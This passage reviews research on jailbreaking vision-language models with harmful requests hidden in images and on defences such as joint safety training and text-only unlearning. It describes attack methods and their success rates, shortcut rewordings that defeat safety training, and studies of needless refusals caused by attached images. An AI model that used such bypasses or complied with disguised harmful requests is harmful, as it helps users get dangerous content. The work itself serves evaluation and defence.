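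The average success rates on the 468 samples were 41.3% for FigStep, 37.5% for MM-SafetyBench and 45.5% for the simple pictures. Average refusal rates were much lower, at 10.6%, 11.5% and 21.5% respectively. About half the replies to the first two sets were therefore neither harmful answers nor refusals, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that these were mostly off-topic. Otter, an early open model, had a success rate of only 1% on FigStep but never refused.

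Among the proprietary models, GPT-4V and Claude 3 refused all 100 simple pictures, but GPT-4V gave harmful answers to 34.5% of the MM-SafetyBench samples. Google's Gemini Pro gave harmful answers to between 51% and 62% of each set.

Two of the open models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, used the same language model, Llama 2. MiniGPT-4's developers left it frozen, while mPLUG-Owl2's trained it further on images and text. On the screenshots, MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5% of the time and mPLUG-Owl2 only 14.5%. This is some evidence for Zhang, Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the further training damaged mPLUG-Owl2's refusals. Freezing gave only partial protection, however. On the simple pictures, MiniGPT-4 refused 1% of the time and gave harmful answers 46% of the time. It may have refused more of the screenshots because many came with a typed jailbreak or a typed harmful request, which may have been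 similar to what the frozen language model had learned to refuse.

### The same prompts typed and pictured

A more direct comparison came in April 2026. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, took 1,000 harmful prompts from an existing benchmark and sent each one to four models as typed text and as black words on a white image, with a neutral instruction to follow the image. They define the modality gap as

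$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{image} - \mathrm{ASR}_{text}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. A positive gap means that images are the more effective route, and a negative one means that typed text is. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted any useful information as a success, even with warnings attached. The table shows success rates in per cent, and takes the gap from the font size that worked best on each model.

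| Model | Typed text | Image, best font size | Gap (points) | Image, 6-pixel font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 | −27.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 | −25.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0 | 75.5 | −9.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 | −0.7 | 23.9 |

Attacks succeeded less often as images than as text on all four models, even though choosing the best of twelve font sizes favours images. Success rose steeply as the font size increased from 6 pixels to about 10–12, then levelled off. Larger letters don't seem to help an attack once the model can read the words.

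Distortions that made the image harder to read had a similar effect. Heavy blur cut the success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral. Rotating the image by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate on both models and lowered it from 43.4% to 24.9% on Qwen3-VL, but the rate on GPT-4o stayed at about 6%. Random noise, a grey background and inverted colours changed little.

Small differences in these results may be chance. Qwen3-VL scored 48.2% on undistorted images with a 20-pixel font in the font-size experiment but 43.4% on the same kind of image in the distortion experiment, so its gap of −0.7 points is best read as no clear difference.

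Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict success without querying the target model. They used separate embedding models, which represent text and images as vectors in a shared space, and measured the distance between each prompt p and its picture I:

$$d(p,I) = \left\lVert \frac{v_I}{\lVert v_I\rVert} - \frac{v_p}{\lVert v_p\rVert} \right\rVert$$

The distance between the two vectors, v_p and v_I, is 0 when they point the same way and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. With one embedding model, JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 to 1.090 as the font size increased from 6 to 28 pixels. Across font sizes, a smaller distance went with a higher success rate on every target, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 for the two embedding models tested.

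The distance probably measures how legible the picture is. It is much less useful for predicting whether a model will comply with a request it can read. Prompts from GPTFuzz, an automated method for generating jailbreaks, had the smallest average distance of the four types in the sample, at 1.07, but GPT-4o complied with none of them when they were presented as images. It complied with 38.4% of those from TAP, another automated method, which had an average distance of 1.12.

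### Why typed text can be the better route

All 1,000 prompts already contained a jailbreak designed for typed text. The typed score therefore measures how well these jailbreaks work in their original form, and the image score measures how well they still work after the text is converted to a picture.

Some jailbreak prompts work much less often as images than as text. GCG, an automated method, adds a string of characters to a request and uses a language model's gradients to choose the string's tokens. GCG prompts succeeded on GPT-4o 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% of the time as images. They made up 23% of the sample but account for nearly three fifths of the overall gap between typed and image success rates on GPT-4o. GCG prompts probably do worse as images because the string depends on particular tokens, which the model doesn't receive when it reads a picture.

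That can't be the whole explanation, because the other three types of jailbreak also worked less well as images on GPT-4o and Claude. GCG prompts also worked about equally well in both forms on Qwen3-VL, succeeding 71.6% of the time as text and 72.9% as images, perhaps because the model would have answered many of those requests without the added string.

The result looks very different when the typed requests contain no jailbreaks. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plain harmful requests to five models as text alone, as text with an unrelated photograph, and as FigStep images. The table gives success rates in per cent.

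| Model | Typed text | Typed text with unrelated photograph | FigStep image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7 | 4.8 | 29 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6 | 10.9 | 73 |

Both studies tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Typed jailbreaks succeeded 35.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 46.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but plain typed requests succeeded only about 1% of the time, which leaves almost no room for images to do worse than text. The studies also used different judges, but a difference this large probably comes mainly from the prompts. On the three open models, FigStep images were clearly more effective than plain typed requests, although part of that advantage may come from FigStep's wording.

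Some models refuse more when an image is present, as the blank-image tests showed. In one *MultiTrust* experiment, researchers asked models to continue 80 toxic passages. GPT-4V refused 26.2% of the passages when given text alone and 98.6% when an unrelated image accompanied them. Many open models refused less often with the image, and CogVLM's refusal rate fell from 66.2% to 13.6%. This older result is consistent with both a negative gap on a proprietary model and a positive gap on an open one.

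Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B refuses more harmless requests when a blank image accompanies them. This kind of caution doesn't necessarily protect a model when a harmful request is inside the image. When Chen, Dawoud and colleagues typed 313 harmful requests and attached an unrelated photograph, the same model answered none of them, but FigStep images, which contain the request as written text, succeeded 13% of the time.

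Hosted models raise a further problem because the provider may block a request before it reaches the model. In another experiment by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, Claude's service blocked all 313 requests whose images included patches of random noise, and 41.5% of those whose images included scenes related to the request. The researchers declined to interpret Claude's results there as refusals by the model. *Reading Between the Pixels* turned off the guardrails on its three hosted models, so filters are less likely to explain its negative gaps.

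Finally, a model may fail to read or understand the picture, as with 6-pixel text. This lowers the attack's success rate without making the model any better at refusing.

### Results on newer models

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. They built four attacks that hide a harmful request in images, and made a typed version of each for comparison. The first puts the request in code. The second replaces a harmful object with something innocent, and the third does the same with harmful lettering; in both, the surrounding scene suggests the original. The fourth expresses the harmful concepts as riddles.

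Three language models scored the replies by majority vote, and ties went to the lower score. The researchers allowed several attempts per request and counted only the best one. The table shows each gap in percentage points, again as image rate minus text rate.

| Model | Code | Replaced object | Replaced lettering | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +30.2 | −4.0 | +4.8 | −25.8 |
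| Gemini 3 Flash | +8.2 | −6.8 | −26.0 | −15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.6 | +26.6 | +29.6 | no typed result |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.5 | −5.4 | −2.5 | −11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.5 | +2.1 | +19.1 | −23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.6 | +6.1 | +22.0 | −22.0 |

Azulay and colleagues compared attacks delivered as text and as images, and images succeeded more often in 11 of the 23 comparisons and text in 12. These results support the claim that a model's resistance to an attack in text does not reliably predict its resistance to the same attack in images. Azulay and colleagues present them as evidence for a broader claim, that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images, but the example they highlight has the largest gap in favor of images in their table. In that example, coded requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 10.7% of the time as text and 40.9% as images.

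The picture and typed versions were only loosely equivalent in some cases. The typed counterpart of a doctored photograph was a set of sentences with words replaced, which may reveal more or less than the photograph does. Riddles worked less well as pictures than as text on every model that had a result for the typed version. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, because models misunderstood the pictured riddles more often. If so, those attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting images.

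The same team also reran FigStep. With up to five attempts, it succeeded 45.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B, but only 3.8% on GPT-5.2 and 11.3% on the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B. MM-SafetyBench pictures that combined a scene with words instead succeeded more often on the smaller Qwen model (60.8%) than on the larger one (44.6%). A developer can't assume that these attacks are obsolete, or that a result for one model applies to another in the same family.

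### Training on images and text together

According to D'Incà and colleagues, vision-language models mostly inherit refusal from their language models because unsafe multimodal examples are hard to collect. The main defense against image attacks has been to collect such examples anyway and train on them.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this approach from training that strengthens a single component. Some researchers, for instance, fine-tune the vision encoder to resist optimised changes to an image while preserving the encoder's normal features. This might help against such changes, but it is unlikely to stop a request written legibly in the image, because a good encoder should represent the words accurately.

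Joint training uses datasets such as VLGuard, which pairs harmful text or harmful combinations of image and text with refusals, and harmless combinations with answers. SPA-VL, a larger dataset, instead gives a preferred and a rejected response to each question about an image. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on VLGuard. Its attack success rate on VLGuard's unsafe questions was close to zero, so the training had worked on requests like those in the dataset.

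The researchers then reworded the questions to begin with a common question word, without changing their meaning or the accompanying images. This raised the success rate to 29% with one attempt per question, above 50% with three, and close to 90% with more. Paraphrases that didn't begin with that word remained ineffective. The model had probably learned to associate the word with answering, because it opened more than 80% of the harmless questions in the training data.

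The same shortcut caused needless refusals. Another opening word appeared only in VLGuard's unsafe questions, and adding it to a harmless question could make the trained model refuse. Chen, Yao and colleagues report that unlearning with NPO or RMU, instead of training on refusals, cut unnecessary refusals by more than 84% and attack success by up to 60%. Their diagnosis is convincing because changing one word could make the model refuse or comply. This also shows that training on images does not ensure that refusals depend on them.

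The presence of an image may act as a similar shortcut in models already in use. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues repeated their blank-image test with an irrelevant line drawing, refusals of harmless but sensitive requests rose from 10% to 58% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 13% to 44% on GPT-4o mini. Telling these two models and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to ignore a blank image removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase in refusals that the image caused.

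Blank images reduced harmful answers by 5 to 18 percentage points on the hosted models. One open model had little room to improve, since it answered only 2% of harmful requests without an image, but attaching an image raised its refusal rate on harmless requests by 29 percentage points. It was not possible to tell from the replies alone whether safety training had caused this.

There is less evidence on whether joint training holds for unfamiliar kinds of images. According to the survey, VLGuard and a later dataset, Robust-VLGuard, make models more resistant to jailbreaks and to random noise added to images. Noise is a fairly mild test because the picture otherwise stays the same.

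Tests by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues suggest that proprietary models can resist some kinds of pictured request but not others. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to FigStep images, but it gave them 81% to 83% of the time when the words in the picture were disguised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time in both cases, but 32% of the time when distracting images surrounded the pictured text. Neither company has published its training images, so these results can't show which kinds of picture were unfamiliar to the models. They do show that a near-zero rate on FigStep is weak evidence that a model is safe against other pictures.

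Small changes to the layout can affect how often a harmful request succeeds. On Gemma 3, altering only what surrounded a written request raised the success rate from 29% to as high as 64%. With the same changes, the rate stayed between 13% and 15% on Qwen3-VL-8B and at zero on GPT-4o.

Checking the reply avoids some of these difficulties, because a harmful answer is text whatever the form of the request. Azulay and colleagues tried a small classifier, applied to the model's output, that flagged most of the harmful replies to their coded pictures and rarely flagged refusals. Such a classifier can protect a hosted service without anyone anticipating each new kind of image. But it leaves the model unchanged, and anyone running an open model can leave the classifier out.

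## Harmful behaviour unlearned from text, then tested with images

Unlearning changes the model itself, unlike a classifier that checks its replies. Several groups have tried to stop harmful answers to every kind of input by unlearning with text alone. The resulting models usually also gave far fewer harmful answers to requests with images, though how well this works depends heavily on which pictures the researchers chose for the test. There is much less evidence that training on images as well brings no further benefit.

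### The three-part loss

The main experiments share a loss from earlier work on text-only models. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) applied it to vision-language models in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, the published version of *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, and Balaji and colleagues adopted it with the same weights:

$$L = -\eta_h\,L_{CE}(x_h, y_h) + \eta_r\,L_{CE}(x_h, y_r) + \eta_u\,D_{KL}\left(p_{ref}\,\|\,p_\theta;\,x_n\right)$$

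Here x_h is a harmful request, y_h a harmful answer to it, y_r a refusal and x_n a benign input. L_CE, the cross-entropy, is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of an answer, so it falls as the answer becomes more likely. The weights η_h, η_r and η_u are 0.5, 1 and 1. Training adjusts the model to minimise L.

The first term makes harmful answers less likely. Because of its minus sign, minimising it amounts to gradient ascent on the harmful answer's loss. The second term trains the model to give a fixed refusal, such as "I cannot assist with this". Without it, the model would not learn what to write instead of the harmful answer. The third term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on benign inputs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities, p_θ, have moved from those of a frozen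 copy of the original, p_ref. The divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

In an example with invented numbers, each answer is a single token. Before training, the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the refusal 0.1, so the cross-entropies are 0.69 and 2.30 and the loss is −0.35 + 2.30 + 0 = 1.95. Training lowers the harmful answer's probability to 0.01 and raises the refusal's to 0.9, which changes the cross-entropies to 4.61 and 0.11. On a benign question with two possible next tokens, the probabilities drift from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, a divergence of 0.19. The loss falls to −2.30 + 0.11 + 0.19 = −2.00, even though the model now gives both tokens on the benign question equal probability.

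The balance between the terms therefore matters. *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the weights in a similar loss, which had one term that pushed the model away from harmful answers and two that preserved normal ones. With a weight of 0.5 on the first term and 0.75 on each of the others, two versions of the method scored 49% and 59% on a science test. With 1.5 on the first term and 0.25 on the others, both scored zero.

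The third term also protects only the kind of input it includes. In text unlearning, the benign examples are text too, so nothing in the loss directly preserves the model's answers about images.

### The first strong result

Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, each with a seven-billion-parameter language model. They took harmful text from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of questions and answers, and benign text from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared unlearning on this text with three kinds of training on images.

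They tested the resulting models on two sets of image attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs harmless-sounding typed instructions with images whose pixels an attacker has altered to convey something harmful. JailbreakV combines images with typed jailbreaks from several sources. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on LLaVA-1.5, as classified by Llama Guard.

| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailbreakV |
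|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Refusal training on FigStep images | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Refusal training on JailbreakV images | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Unlearning on text alone cut the success rate of the Jailbreak in Pieces attack by a factor of ten, as the bottleneck argument predicts. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a different language model, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.1%.

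Unlearning also did better than ordinary refusal training on the same FigStep images. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that refusal training teaches a fixed reply to prompts the model recognises. If an attack gets the model to produce the first few harmful words, each word makes the next more likely. The first term of the unlearning loss lowers the probability of harmful words throughout the answer, so an unlearned model can stop producing harmful content partway through. They give an example of this but present the explanation as a hypothesis.

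### Whether images add anything

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that adding images to text unlearning has no benefit. Their experiments can't establish this, because the two versions also differed in their training data. The text version used a broad set of harmful questions, while the image version used only FigStep, which is small and presents every request in the same visual style.

The last two rows of the table suggest how much the choice of image dataset matters. With refusal training, replacing FigStep with the more varied JailbreakV cut the attack success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces from 61.1% to 7.9%, almost exactly the rate after text unlearning. The table has no row for unlearning on JailbreakV images. Since unlearning beat refusal training on FigStep, it might well have matched or beaten text unlearning if it had used JailbreakV. The researchers attribute the weaker image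 results to poor coverage and acknowledge that their choice of datasets may have biased the comparison.

The gap is also smaller in the preprint's human ratings. Three volunteers judged 252 replies from LLaVA-1.5 without knowing which version had produced them. On Jailbreak in Pieces, they rated 7.7% of replies harmful after text unlearning and 16.2% after image unlearning, whereas Llama Guard had put the image version at 28.5%. On FigStep, they rated 53.8% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 5.7% after text unlearning and 4.6% after image unlearning. The samples were small, but Chakraborty and colleagues had trained the image version on these very pictures, so the text version did well to come so close.

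In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked why training on text did so well on benchmarks designed for images. They ran a safety classifier on four such benchmarks, first on the image and typed text together and then on the typed text alone. In JailbreakV, the classifier flagged 65.4% of the pairs as harmful, and for 65.0% of all pairs it also flagged the text alone. The difference was under one percentage point in all four benchmarks. A model can therefore refuse nearly all of these requests without using the image, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model handles images.

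Hu and colleagues then built a test of 2,241 image-question pairs in which the typed question sounds neutral and only the picture makes it risky. LLaVA-1.5 gave safe replies to 6.6% of them. Preference training with DPO raised this to 27.0% when it used images and text together, but only to 14.0% when it used text alone. Because these results are for DPO rather than the three-part loss, they don't directly refute the claim about unlearning. They show that an advantage from training on images can go undetected on the older benchmarks.

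This criticism applies to the JailbreakV column in the table, but less to Jailbreak in Pieces, whose typed instructions are supposed to be harmless. In one example from Chakraborty and colleagues' paper, the typed instruction is to identify the objects in the picture and explain how to make them. The fall from 75.7% to 7.5% on Jailbreak in Pieces is therefore the better evidence that text unlearning affects harm conveyed by an image.

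When Hu and colleagues ran text unlearning themselves, LLaVA-1.5 responded safely to 95.2% of JailbreakV requests but scored zero on two tests of general ability with images, MME and MM-Vet (down from 29.8 on MM-Vet). The unlearned model tended to repeat itself, and repetitive replies are rarely harmful, so its safety score is less impressive than it looks.

Chakraborty and colleagues saw no such collapse. Their model's accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, was 68.2% before text unlearning and 68.5% after. VQA-v2 requires only a word or a short phrase, but their model also still wrote varied answers to questions that called for longer ones. Training with a loss that protects only text can cause such a collapse, but doesn't always. Another text-only unlearning method in the comparison by Hu and colleagues was about as safe on JailbreakV and scored 26.7 on MM-Vet.

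### Three connectors, in both directions

Balaji and colleagues repeated the text experiment on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, unlearning from 1,500 PKU-SafeRLHF examples and testing on 500 FigStep images. They also tested the reverse, from images to text, by unlearning from 1,500 JailbreakV examples and asking 72 typed questions of their own. The questions covered 12 harmful subjects that also appear in JailbreakV, each phrased in six ways, such as a direct request, an academic question or a scene in a novel. In both experiments, they trained LoRA matrices only in the language model.

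The table gives percentages before and after unlearning. A non-refusal is any reply without a stock refusal phrase, and the other columns show the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 judged unsafe.

| Model | Text → FigStep, non-refusals | Text → FigStep, unsafe | Images → typed, non-refusals | Images → typed, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6 → 0.9 | 33.8 → 0.4 | 73.6 → 40.3 | 36.1 → 13.9 |
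| InstructBLIP | 96.6 → 4.4 | 12.4 → 0.0 | 95.2 → 3.1 | 15.3 → 2.8 |
| IDEFICS | 92.6 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 31.9 | 31.9 → 9.7 |

After text unlearning, under 0.5% of replies to FigStep were unsafe on all three models. This was a demanding test only for LLaVA-1.5. IDEFICS had given almost no unsafe replies to FigStep before unlearning, so its final rate of zero is not evidence that the unlearning transferred to images. But its rate of non-refusals fell from 92.6% to zero, which shows that text training changed how it responded to these images.

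Unlearning with images worked well on new JailbreakV examples, with non-refusals below 1% on every model, but it carried over less reliably to typed questions. There were only 72 typed questions, so each reply changes the rate by 1.4 percentage points, and LLaVA's 13.9% represents ten replies counted as unsafe. Answering a few of these questions isn't necessarily a failure, because they have ordinary professional uses, such as one about materials for controlled demolition in mining.

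The JailbreakV examples used for training with images also contain typed text, which Hu and colleagues found usually reveals the harm. LLaVA-1.5 was therefore trained on harmful typed wording, yet it still failed to refuse 40% of typed questions afterwards. It may have learned to refuse only when an image was present, or only when the text resembled a JailbreakV prompt, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. *PULSE* (2025) reports a similar pattern for facts, with unlearning lowering accuracy much less on typed questions than on questions with images.

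Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their connectors. InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors, which they believe ties images closely to language, so that a change learned from images also affects text. In LLaVA, the image vectors are placed alongside the text tokens, and the language model can learn to handle the two separately. IDEFICS connects to the image at many layers, which in their view weakens the effect of unlearning.

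This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because there is only one model for each kind of connector and the results vary a lot between runs. Two training runs of IDEFICS used the same data and components, but the model failed to refuse 31.9% of the typed questions after one run and 4.2% after the other. The first result is similar to LLaVA-1.5's and the second to InstructBLIP's. The ranking of connectors is not reliable until someone repeats each run several times.

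### Other styles of written picture

The near-zero scores on FigStep did not hold for other images of text. Balaji and colleagues tested the three models that had unlearned from text, without further training, on new images containing harmful requests. The requests came in eleven styles, including plain questions, course materials, recipes, role play, unfinished sentences, other languages, swapped characters and encoded text.

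LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 69.2% of these images, InstructBLIP 57.7% and IDEFICS 64.4%. Llama Guard classified 16.3%, 19.2% and 39.4% of the replies as unsafe, respectively, but these figures may be too low because human raters found that it missed many harmful answers. The paper reports 90 images, but nearly all of its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 104, not 90, so the exact size of the test is unclear.

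Balaji and colleagues describe this as a typographic attack that recovers behaviour suppressed by unlearning. FigStep is also typographic, so the contrast is between styles of typographic image. The models had become safe on one layout and one way of phrasing a request, but not on the others.

The image may not be the main reason. Several of the new styles would also be difficult for a safety-trained model if typed, as the Base64 jailbreak of Claude v1.3 showed. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the image would require typing the same requests into the same unlearned models, and the researchers report no such test.

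The paper also does not report how the models responded to these images before unlearning, so its data do not fully support the word "recovers". The original models failed to refuse 86% to 97% of FigStep images. If they did the same here, unlearning had helped somewhat, but not enough. The missing baseline makes the IDEFICS result hard to interpret. Before unlearning, only 0.3% of its replies to FigStep were unsafe, and after unlearning, 39.4% of its replies to the new images were. Unlearning is unlikely to have caused such a large increase. More probably, some of the new formats worked on IDEFICS and FigStep's never did.

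Despite these gaps, the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on text unlearning. A developer who tested only FigStep would have concluded that all three models were safe against pictures of text.

### Which component has to change

Balaji and colleagues also tested which part of the model needs training. They repeated the image-direction experiment with trainable LoRA matrices in only the vision encoder, only the connector, only the language model, or the connector and language model together. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of requests that the model failed to refuse, first for new JailbreakV examples and then for the 72 typed questions.

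| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 / 73.6 | 90.1 / 95.2 | 76.5 / 100.0 |
| Vision encoder | 59.9 / 73.6 | 26.9 / 96.1 | 50.8 / 100.0 |
| Connector | 41.3 / 73.6 | 83.3 / 100.0 | 3.5 / 100.0 |
| Language model | 0.3 / 44.4 | 0.4 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 4.2 |
| Connector and language model | 0.1 / 26.4 | 88.5 / 91.7 | 0.0 / 36.1 |

The researchers conclude that the language model is the critical component because training only the encoder or connector did not change the results on typed questions. In LLaVA-1.5, typed questions bypass both parts, so the rate had to stay the same, at exactly 73.6%. The test also covers only transfer from images to text, so it can't show which parts must change for text unlearning to work on images.

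More surprisingly, training only the connector in IDEFICS cut the share of JailbreakV requests the model failed to refuse from 76.5% to 3.5%, but it still refused none of the typed questions. A developer could therefore make a model look safe on image requests without changing its language model, and anyone who typed the question could still get a harmful answer.

Training more parts of the model did not reliably help. Training the connector along with the language model improved transfer on LLaVA-1.5 but made it worse on IDEFICS. On InstructBLIP, the combined training barely worked even on JailbreakV. The paper describes InstructBLIP's results with and without the connector as identical, but its appendix contradicts this. There, non-refusals on typed questions are 91.7% with the connector and 2.8% without it.

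To explain why the connectors responded so differently, the researchers measured how much each connector's weights changed when it was trained alone. The total change was 13 for LLaVA's small projection layer, 60 for InstructBLIP's Q-Former and 162 for IDEFICS's attention layers. The researchers argue that a larger connector has more capacity to absorb the unlearning. IDEFICS fits this explanation, but the other two don't: InstructBLIP's connector changed more than four times as much as LLaVA's, yet non-refusals on JailbreakV fell by only 7% of their starting value, compared with 36% on LLaVA-1.5.

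### Changes inside the models

Text unlearning and image unlearning changed the language models in similar places. Balaji and colleagues added up the weight changes in each layer and found that the correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.55 on LLaVA-1.5 to 0.71 on IDEFICS. The largest changes were in the last eight layers. The location of the changes alone therefore doesn't explain why unlearning transfers better in one direction between text and images than in the other.

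They next compared each model's activations before and after unlearning, using a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For the same set of inputs, let X hold the original model's activations at some layer and Y those of the unlearned model, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

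where the double bars with a subscript F stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the inputs have the same pattern of similarities to one another as before. Lower values mean that unlearning has rearranged them.

CKA stayed close to 1 through the early and middle layers of all three models and dropped in the final layers, most sharply for harmful inputs in the input form used for training. This fits suppression better than removal, because the models seem to process harmful requests much as before until the final layers. In five of the six combinations of model and direction, transfer was better when activations for the other input form changed more.

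The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which almost completely stopped complying with FigStep after text unlearning, even though CKA for harmful images was still 0.95. Balaji and colleagues infer that text and images share a decision boundary near the model's output, and that unlearning moved this boundary without changing how the model represents images.

A simpler possibility is that unlearning shifted the activations for all harmful images by the same amount along a refusal direction. CKA would then remain at 1 even though the model now refused the images, because CKA subtracts averages and can't detect a shift that is the same for every input. The steering experiments described earlier produced refusals with this kind of shift. Projecting the activations onto a refusal direction before and after unlearning would show whether it happened here.

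### Choosing which blocks to train

Balaji and colleagues propose a four-step repair called CrossInf. It uses the same three-part loss and training data, but trains only the parts of the language model that seem to affect how it handles both text and image inputs.

CrossInf first divides the model into blocks, each of which is one trainable module in one layer, such as the part of layer 15 that computes attention queries. It then takes 100 examples from the forget set and 50 harmful examples in the other input form. These 50 are only for measurement, not training.

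Second, for each example and block, CrossInf calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change to the block's weights would alter the loss. It keeps only the gradient's length for each of the block's two LoRA matrices. Reducing an example's effect on a block to two numbers makes the calculation fast enough for a model with billions of weights.

Third, it combines these numbers into a matrix of influence scores for each block b:

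$$IF_b = -G_{cross}\,C^{-1}\,G_f^{\top}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n_f}\,G_f^{\top}G_f + \lambda I$$

G_f contains the pairs of numbers for the n_f forget examples, and G_cross contains the pairs for the examples in the other form. C adjusts for the usual size of the gradients in that block, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each entry of the matrix estimates how strongly training on one forget example would affect one example in the other form. The block's score is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

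Fourth, the method ranks the blocks, trains the top k per cent and freezes the rest. The researchers settled on k = 50 for LLaVA-1.5 and k = 30 for the other two models. Scoring the blocks took less than two minutes per model.

The method uses only the lengths of the gradients, not their directions, so a block can score highly if both kinds of example produce large gradients there, even if those gradients point in opposite directions. The score therefore identifies blocks that matter for both input forms, but unlearning from one form in those blocks may not help with the other.

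Unlearning greatly reduced unsafe replies, as measured by Llama Guard. After unlearning from images, unsafe replies to typed questions fell from 13.9% to 1.4% on LLaVA-1.5 and to zero on the other two models. After unlearning from text, unsafe replies to the varied pictures of text fell to zero on all three. Refusals improved much less consistently. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of typed questions that the model did not refuse rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%.

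The researchers highlight the value of k that gave the fewest non-refusals on the pictures of text. Because they picked it using results from that same test, the method looks better than it would in use. The table compares this value with the one they had adopted for each model.

| Model | Ordinary unlearning | CrossInf, adopted k | CrossInf, best k on this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
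| InstructBLIP | 57.7 | 63.5 | 13.5 |
| IDEFICS | 64.4 | 22.1 | 3.8 |

With the adopted values, only IDEFICS improves much, and InstructBLIP fails to refuse slightly more often than with ordinary unlearning. Results also vary erratically with k. IDEFICS failed to refuse 98.1% of the pictures when only the top 10% of blocks were trained, far more than when every block was trained.

The two measures diverge partly because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful. When asked a dangerous question, LLaVA-1.5 might repeat the question several times or write "I don't know" in a loop. The phrase search counts such replies as successful attacks, while Llama Guard correctly classifies them as safe. Llama Guard's result is more relevant to preventing harm, but a score of zero doesn't show whether the model has learned to decline harmful requests or just breaks down when it receives them.

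The method didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. On IDEFICS, accuracy on VQA-v2 was 31.7%, compared with 23.7% before any unlearning and 11.5% after ordinary unlearning. The loss doesn't obviously explain this improvement. A useful further test would be to train the same number of blocks chosen at random. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from changing less of the model, and the influence scores would be unnecessary.

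### Unlearning from images and text together

CrossInf and text unlearning are both meant to avoid the need to collect harmful images. Chen, Deng and colleagues did collect them, for a benchmark called SafeEraser that has 3,000 images and 28,800 question-and-answer pairs. They used it to unlearn harmful answers from two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Of their four methods, one used gradient ascent alone, two combined it with a term that preserved normal answers, and the fourth trained the model to refuse, without gradient ascent.

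All four methods cut attack success on harmful requests from 62–65% to below 3%, both on the training examples and on new ones. Only the fourth produced refusals, and the others mostly produced meaningless replies. On the smaller model, those three also cut the average score on general tests from 64.4 to between 15 and 38, while the fourth kept it at 63.7.

Chakraborty and colleagues think unlearning generalises because training pushes the model away from harmful answers. But in SafeEraser, the method without that push did just as well on new harmful examples and preserved far more of the model's ability. These examples closely resembled the training ones, though, so the push might still help with less familiar attacks.

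All four methods also had the side effect that the models failed to answer 98.6% to 100% of the questions from the forget set when the researchers paired them with harmless pictures. The models had learned to reject the wording of the questions. So even training on images and text together can produce a model that ignores the image.

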